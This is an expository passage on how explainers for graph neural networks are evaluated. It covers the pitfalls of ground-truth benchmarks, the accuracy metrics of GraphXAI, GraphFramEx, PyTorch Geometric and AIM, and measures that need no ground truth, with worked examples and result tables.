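Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, made the general case against trusting planted answers. If a GNN does not use the ground-truth edges, an explainer that describes the GNN correctly will get a low score. They identify five pitfalls:

- **Bias term.** The GNN can predict one class by default when it finds no evidence for another, so no edges are responsible for that prediction. The GNN in the earlier example that predicted "ring" whenever it found no triangle works this way.
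- **Redundant evidence.** The graph contains more evidence than the GNN needs, so the GNN can use one part and ignore the rest. The triangle and the square in a house are an example.
- **Trivial explanations.** A very simple method can recover the answer without examining the GNN. On BA-Shapes, for instance, simply selecting all the edges next to the explained node had a higher accuracy than CF-GNNExplainer.
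- **Weak GNN.** A GNN that predicts poorly may not have learned the intended pattern at all.
- **Misaligned architecture.** The design of the GNN may not suit the rule behind the labels, so the GNN solves the task in another way.

Most of these flaws lower the scores of good explainers, but trivial explanations raise the scores of bad ones, so a high score on a flawed benchmark can be as misleading as a low one.

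Faber and colleagues also built three benchmarks and used them to test five explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, describes the benchmarks as an attempt to alleviate the five pitfalls. The three experiments are named "infection", "community" and "saturation" in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

In the infection task, the GNN predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node, and the correct explanation is the path between them. The GNN can't work out the distance without following the path. But this explanation is unique only if there is a single shortest path. If two paths tie for shortest, either would be enough, and the evidence would be redundant again.

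The saturation experiment concerns negative evidence, meaning parts of the graph that count against the predicted class. For example, if a node belongs to the class "red" because it has more red neighbours than blue ones, the blue neighbours are negative evidence. They also influence the GNN's output, but an explainer that identifies only edges supporting the prediction would miss them. A motif benchmark can't test for this because its answer key contains only supporting edges.

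*GraphFramEx* later found that, of the artificial benchmarks it compared, only those of Faber and colleagues gave results consistent with real data.

### Designing graphs with a safer key

One response to these pitfalls is to generate better graphs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the paper behind the GraphXAI library, introduces a generator called ShapeGGen to avoid three of them: redundant evidence, weak GNNs and trivial explanations.

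ShapeGGen joins many small subgraphs that contain a motif and labels each node by the number of motifs in its neighbourhood. Those motifs are the node's ground-truth explanation. Users can vary the graph's size, how its links are distributed, and whether linked nodes tend to be similar.

When a node's label depends on the number of houses near it, a GNN must take both houses into account to distinguish a node near two houses from a node near one. In BA-Shapes, one house is always enough. The generator therefore makes it more likely that the GNN uses every motif, but the GNN could still count triangles instead of complete houses.

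This affects how to read one of the paper's main findings, that state-of-the-art explainers fail on graphs with large ground-truth explanations. The explainers may be bad at finding large structures. Or the GNN may recognise a large motif from a small part of it, in which case an explainer that returns only that part is correct and the answer key is too large.

Tortorella (2025) addresses misaligned architectures with OpenGraphXAI, a suite of 15 datasets derived from real molecules. The suite also includes code to generate more than 2,000 others. Its motifs are ones that GNNs can learn, according to the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which compares two graphs by repeatedly relabelling each node based on its neighbours' labels. If the test cannot tell two graphs apart, neither can an ordinary GNN. For example, when all nodes have the same features, a six-node ring looks the same as two separate triangles,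 because every node has two neighbours in both. A benchmark that required a GNN to distinguish them would have a clear answer, but the GNN could never use it.

Passing the test shows that a GNN can learn a motif, but a trained GNN may still rely on an easier cue. The size of the collection also helps, because a flaw in one dataset has less effect on an average over many.

### Checking the key against the model

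Evaluators can also test the key itself. *GInX-Eval* (2023) does this by including the ground truth among the methods it evaluates. It removes the edges that a method ranks highest, trains the GNN a little further on the reduced graphs to accustom it to missing edges, and measures how much accuracy the GNN loses. A good ranking puts the most informative edges first, so removing them should cause a large loss.

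Three reference rankings put the explainers' results in context. "Truth" ranks the ground-truth edges first, "Random" ranks edges at random, and "Inverse" scores each edge as 1 minus its ground-truth value, so the ground-truth edges come last. In a graph with 100 edges, six of which form the ground-truth motif, removing the six top-ranked edges would delete the whole motif under Truth, an average of 0.36 motif edges under Random, and none under Inverse.

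If Truth causes no greater loss than Random, the planted edges are not informative for the GNN, and agreement with them is a poor measure of an explainer. The test applies to the five of the paper's six datasets that have ground truth, including BA-2motifs, MUTAG and a set of molecules with benzene rings.

But the extra training makes the result harder to interpret. A GNN that originally relied on the houses may learn to use another cue once they are gone, so a small drop in performance does not prove that it did not use them before. A large drop is good evidence that nothing else in the graph can easily replace the missing edges, but only indirect evidence of what the original GNN used.

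Tai and colleagues (2026) argue that ROC AUC remains the best main measure if the answer key is reliable. They accept Faber and colleagues' warning that the score is only as valid as the ground truth, but say that all their datasets have been "independently verified" to match how self-interpretable GNNs make decisions. That verification comes from a 2025 paper by three of the four authors and one other colleague, so it is not independent in the usual sense.

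It is relevant to their own experiments, though, since they mostly reuse the trained models released with that paper. It would be less relevant to a study of GNNExplainer on an ordinary GNN, because an answer key that suits one model may not suit another trained on the same data.

Their results also show the danger of relying on Fid− instead. On Mutagenicity, an extra training objective raised a graph attention network's average edge score from 88.66% to 99.99%, so the explanation covered practically the whole molecule. Fid− improved from 0.37% to a perfect 0.00%, while ROC AUC fell from 91.71% to 81.79%. The 81.79% figure varied a great deal between runs (a standard deviation of 12 points), but a fall was the appropriate change because the explanation had become less selective.

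Tai and colleagues took their Mutagenicity data from the PGExplainer repository, so their answer key is probably the NH₂ and NO₂ groups that Tan and colleagues reject. GSAT, another of the self-interpretable GNNs, has a ROC AUC of 99.01% against that key. Unless NH₂ bonds are very few of the edges the key marks as correct, the model must give them high scores, whether or not they help cause mutations. A key can therefore be chemically doubtful and still describe what a particular GNN relies on.

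## GraphXAI, GraphFramEx and later attempts at one definition

Since 2022, several groups have published benchmarks that prescribe a way to score explanations. The benchmarks use different formulas for accuracy and different methods for reducing an explainer's graded importance scores to the explanation that is scored.

### GraphXAI's Jaccard index

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, the paper behind the GraphXAI library, calls its measure graph explanation accuracy (GEA). It is the Jaccard index between the explanation and the ground truth, and it can compare nodes, edges or node features. If a prediction has several valid ground-truth explanations, GEA takes the best match:

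GEA = the highest value of TP / (TP + FP + FN) over all valid answers

The score depends on which answers the evaluators list as valid. In GraphXAI's benzene dataset, each benzene ring in a molecule is a separate valid answer. If a molecule has two separate rings, an explanation with one ring scores 6/6 = 1, while an explanation with both scores 6/12 = 0.50 because the second ring counts as six wrong atoms. If the evaluators also listed the pair as a valid answer, both explanations would score 1. The paper allows combinations of chemical groups for two other molecule datasets.

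For MUTAG, the paper describes the answer in three ways. The GEA definition mentions carbon rings with NH₂ or NO₂, the dataset description lists five chemical groups, and a summary table lists only NH₂ and NO₂. GraphXAI's version keeps only the 1,768 of 4,337 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of the chosen groups.

GraphXAI's experiments keep only the top 25% of nodes, edges or features in every explanation, which limits the possible score. Explainer A from the earlier example would return 25 of its 100 edges, including all six true ones, for a GEA of 6/25 = 0.24. No ranking could score higher under this rule, although A's top six edges alone would score 0.50. An average MUTAG molecule has 29 atoms, so an explanation contains about seven. If the answer is a single NO₂ group, the maximum score is 3/7 = 0.43. For an average molecule in the benzene dataset, with 21 atoms,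 the maximum is about 5/6 = 0.83.

The next table gives the GEA of node explanations for eight explainers and a random selection. The artificial graph comes from GraphXAI's generator. GIN and GCN are two types of GNN, and GuidedBP is another gradient-based explainer.

| Explainer | Artificial, GIN | Artificial, GCN | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride–carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
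| Grad | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| GuidedBP | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.036 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.042 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |

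SubgraphX leads clearly on the artificial graph and on benzene, but it scores close to zero on fluoride–carbonyl and slightly below random on MUTAG. Five of the eight explainers score below random on MUTAG, though some of these differences are within the margin of error.

The random baseline's selection doesn't depend on the GNN, yet its score on the same artificial graph falls from 0.148 with GIN to 0.075 with GCN, and the paper doesn't explain why. GNNExplainer's score barely changes (0.102 with GIN, 0.103 with GCN), so it is below the baseline with GIN and above it with GCN.

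GraphXAI keeps accuracy separate from "faithfulness", which measures how well an explanation preserves the GNN's output. The two measures can rank explainers in opposite orders. Among the three explainers that score edges, SubgraphX has the highest accuracy (0.271) and the worst faithfulness, while PGExplainer has the lowest accuracy (0.117) and the best faithfulness. The paper's finding that explainers fail on large ground-truth explanations is based on faithfulness scores, not GEA.

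### GraphFramEx's F1 score

*GraphFramEx* uses "Acc" for the F1 score against the ground truth. In its tests on artificial graphs such as BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, it cuts each explanation to the number of edges in the motif. At that size, an F1 over edges equals the top-K match rate. But the paper doesn't specify whether its F1 counts edges or nodes, and it describes the ground truth as the nodes of the motif. The same number of edges can connect different numbers of nodes, so a node-based F1 would not be a top-K match rate.

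The paper also includes a table that marks the kinds of evaluation each earlier paper carried out. The "Acc" column again stands for F1, but the rows include PGExplainer, which reported ROC AUC, and CF-GNNExplainer, whose accuracy is probably the share of removed edges that lie in the motif. A second table, for graph classification, defines "Acc" as "AUC, F1-score". These tables can help a reader find papers that compared explanations with a ground truth, but they don't identify the measure each paper used.

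The last column of the first table gives the GNN's test accuracy, meaning how well it classified nodes, and does not measure the explanations. PGExplainer's entry, 0.92–1.00, is easy to mistake for explanation accuracy because its explanation scores are similar, at 0.873 to 0.987. Zorro's entry, 0.48–0.79, shows only that some of the GNNs it explained were weak, but a reader who made the same mistake would think Zorro was the worst explainer in the table.

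### Rankings on artificial and real graphs

*GraphFramEx* compares explainers on real graphs with the characterization score, which needs no ground truth. The score is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, so an explanation scores well only if the GNN's prediction stays the same with the explanation alone and changes when the explanation is removed from the graph.

On the artificial graphs, personalized PageRank had the highest F1 and the best characterization score. This method scores edges without using the GNN, by simulating a random walk that keeps restarting at the explained node. But on ten real graphs, including citation networks and Wikipedia pages, it did not find the important parts. Saliency, a gradient-based method, had one of the lowest F1 scores on every artificial dataset but the best overall characterization score on the real ones.

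The evidence is stronger for PageRank, because its ranking changes even when the characterization score is used for both kinds of graph. For Saliency, the paper compares F1 on artificial graphs with the characterization score on real ones, so the change of measure may explain part of the reversal. Node features may explain another part, because all nodes in the artificial graphs have the same features, while the real graphs have informative ones that a gradient-based method can use.

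Rankings also differ between real datasets. On a graph of about 289,000 nodes built from eBay transactions, GNNExplainer best explained why the GNN had flagged transactions as fraudulent.

The paper concludes that accuracy is not the right metric, because a GNN may rely on something other than the motif. It recommends using real data or the three benchmarks by Faber and colleagues. It supports those benchmarks with published results, since its own experiments use only the older kind of artificial graph.

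### When average F1 and average Jaccard disagree

GraphXAI's Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), as noted earlier. To see why, let E be the total number of mistakes, FP + FN. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E)

2 − F1 = (2TP + 2E) / (2TP + E)

Dividing the first by the second gives

F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + E) = Jaccard index

The two measures therefore agree on the order of single explanations, but their averages over several explanations can disagree. Suppose explainer X gets one prediction completely right and another completely wrong, while explainer Y is mediocre on both:

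| | F1 scores | Mean F1 | Jaccard indices | Mean Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer X | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Explainer Y | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.38 |

Y has the higher mean F1, and X has the higher mean Jaccard index. Converting F1 to Jaccard leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged but lowers every score in between, so explainers that are often half right lose more when scored by Jaccard. Y would need an F1 of 0.67 on both predictions to tie with X on mean Jaccard.

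A published average of one measure therefore cannot be converted to the other. If the mean Jaccard index is m, the mean F1 can be anywhere from m to 2m / (1 + m). On the artificial graph with GIN, SubgraphX has the highest mean Jaccard index, 0.324, so its mean F1 is between 0.32 and 0.49. GradCAM is second with 0.222, so its mean F1 is between 0.22 and 0.36. These ranges overlap, so GradCAM could in principle have the higher mean F1. With GCN, SubgraphX's mean F1 must be at least 0.38 and the runner-up's at most 0.32, so SubgraphX would lead on both measures.

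### The metrics in PyTorch Geometric

The ground-truth function in PyTorch Geometric returns five scores, none of which is the Jaccard index. Its "accuracy" is classification accuracy, which differs from both GraphXAI's GEA and GraphFramEx's "Acc". Debian's copy of *test_basic_metric.py*, from version 2.6.1 of the library, checks for the same five scores. Users who want GEA can calculate the Jaccard index from F1, but they have to convert each explanation's score before averaging.

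The default threshold of 0.5 also applies to the ground truth. If an evaluator supplies a graded ground truth, edges with an importance of 0.4 count as wrong by default but as correct if the threshold is lowered to 0.3. Changing the threshold can therefore change both the explanation and the ground truth it is compared with.

The function scores every entry in the masks it receives, so the user also decides which edges are candidates.

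### Separate accuracies for predictions and for models

The measures so far apply to explanations of individual predictions. Some methods instead produce model-level explanations, which are patterns that a GNN associates with a whole class. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) proposes a framework called AIM, with a separate accuracy for each kind of explanation.

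A1, the instance-level accuracy, is the Jaccard index between the nodes in an explanation and those in the ground truth. A2, the model-level accuracy, compares the patterns that the model has learned with the true motifs:

A2 = 1 − average over the true motifs of (edit distance to the closest learned pattern)

The edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, but the definition doesn't specify how to normalise it. Turning a square into a house takes three changes: one new node and two new edges. A2 would be 0.73 if this were divided by the 11 nodes and edges of the house, or 0.84 if it were divided by the 19 nodes and edges of both graphs.

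Adding extra patterns also can never lower A2. If there are two true motifs, a model with 20 learned patterns needs only two good ones for a perfect score. AIM has a separate measure of redundancy, but it detects only patterns that respond to the same graphs.

Proszewska and Siddharth report both accuracies for three models that learn such patterns. BAMultiShapes is an artificial dataset with several kinds of motif.

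| Model | BA-2motifs, A1 | BA-2motifs, A2 | BAMultiShapes, A1 | BAMultiShapes, A2 | MUTAG, A1 | MUTAG, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

On BAMultiShapes and MUTAG, the model with the highest A1 does not have the highest A2. The A2 scores are hard to judge because no baseline shows what an arbitrary small graph would score.

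A1 needs a baseline too. A graph in BA-2motifs has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif, so an explanation consisting of the whole graph scores 5/25 = 0.20. In the paper's comparison of explainers, GNNExplainer scores 0.20 on a graph attention network, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which would fit explanations that cover nearly the whole graph. The cut-off rule permits such large explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth choose the cut-off that gives the highest A1, which tunes the explanation to the ground truth, much as setting K to the size of the motif does.

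Two frameworks can both use the Jaccard index and still give very different scores on MUTAG. GNNExplainer's A1 in AIM is 0.77 on a GIN, while its GEA in GraphXAI is 0.031. AIM cites the 1991 source of the smaller MUTAG dataset, whereas GraphXAI uses a selection from the larger one. The two frameworks also cut explanations down differently.

Even without a change of dataset, the schemes give explainer A very different accuracies:

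| Scheme | What "accuracy" means | Rule for the explanation's size | Score of explainer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphXAI | Jaccard index | Top 25% | 0.24 |
| GraphFramEx | F1 | Size of the true answer | 0.67 |
| PyTorch Geometric | Classification accuracy | Scores above 0.5, by default | 0.96 if six edges pass |
| AIM, instance level | Jaccard index over nodes | Cut-off with the highest accuracy | At most 0.57 if applied to edges |

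### Evaluation without a ground truth

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, leave accuracy out altogether. They argue that an explanation should reflect the GNN's behaviour, not human-defined labels, and that a measure without a reference answer also works on companies' private data. Their framework has four measures:

- Stability is how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs repeatedly on the same input.
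- Effective compactness is the number of top-ranked edges or features that the evaluator must remove or replace before the prediction changes.
- Pertinence is how often changes made in the explainer's order lower the GNN's output more than the same number of changes in a random order.
- Time is how long the explainer takes.

Pertinence comes closest to replacing accuracy. It compares the explainer's order of removals with a random order. Suppose it takes four removals to change a prediction. If the explainer's order has lowered the output more than the random order at three of those four steps, its pertinence against that random order is 0.75. A tie at any step counts against the explainer. The final score is the average over many random orders.

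Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations with eight explainers on ten tasks. Stability was generally high, but several widely used explainers had very low pertinence, which a benchmark that measured only stability would have missed. No explainer was best at everything.

Effective compactness can rate a failed explanation above a successful one. If no number of removals changes the prediction, the score is the number of edges in the computation graph, capped at 100. A failed explanation in a 19-edge graph therefore scores 19, which looks better than a successful one that needed 30 removals in a larger graph. Both effective compactness and pertinence also depend on how the GNN responds to altered graphs that may be unlike its training data.

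Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) argue in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* that accuracy cannot apply to model-level explanations because nobody knows which motif the classifier relies on. They say fidelity measures don't work either, because a generated pattern rarely appears as an exact part of any real graph, so there is usually nothing to remove.

This conflicts with AIM's A2, which assigns an accuracy to model-level explanations. A2 avoids the practical problem, since an edit distance can compare any two graphs. The first objection still applies, because a pattern that matches the planted motif may differ from what the GNN uses. But as the previous section showed, that objection also applies to explanations of individual predictions, so it doesn't justify treating accuracy as valid for one kind of explanation but not the other.

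Saha and Bandyopadhyay instead represent graphs and patterns as points in the classifier's internal space, and treat a pattern as covering the graphs within a certain distance of it. Suppose a classifier assigns 100 graphs to a class and an explainer returns three patterns. The first covers 60 graphs, the second covers 40, of which 20 are new, and the third covers 30, none of them new. The three proposed measures would be:

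| Measure | What it shows | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of graphs near at least one pattern | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| Greedy Gain Area | How quickly coverage builds up | (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.73 |
| Overlap | Amount of repeated coverage | (60 + 40 + 30 − 80) / 80 | 0.63 |

None of these requires a ground-truth motif, but they don't show whether a pattern makes sense to a chemist. That is one reason to compare explanations with known structures.

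### Evidence of adoption

GraphFramEx has influenced the PyTorch Geometric library. The documentation for *torch_geometric.explain* refers readers to GraphFramEx for the distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data, and the library also implements the characterization score (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*). The library has not adopted GraphFramEx's use of "accuracy" for F1, and it still offers the ground-truth measures that GraphFramEx advises against relying on.

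*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* cites GraphXAI for its stability and fairness formulas and GraphFramEx for its characterization score, but it uses neither benchmark's definition of accuracy. It defines accuracy as the share of true features found, but its formula divides the number of features the explainer identified by the number of true ones. Read literally, the formula would give an accuracy of 2 to an explainer that returned twelve edges when six were true.

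*QGShap* uses the Jaccard index and GraphXAI's name for it, while *B-cos GNNs* and AIM use the index without the name. GraphXAI, *B-cos GNNs* and AIM each set the size of the explanation by a different rule, so their scores are not directly comparable.
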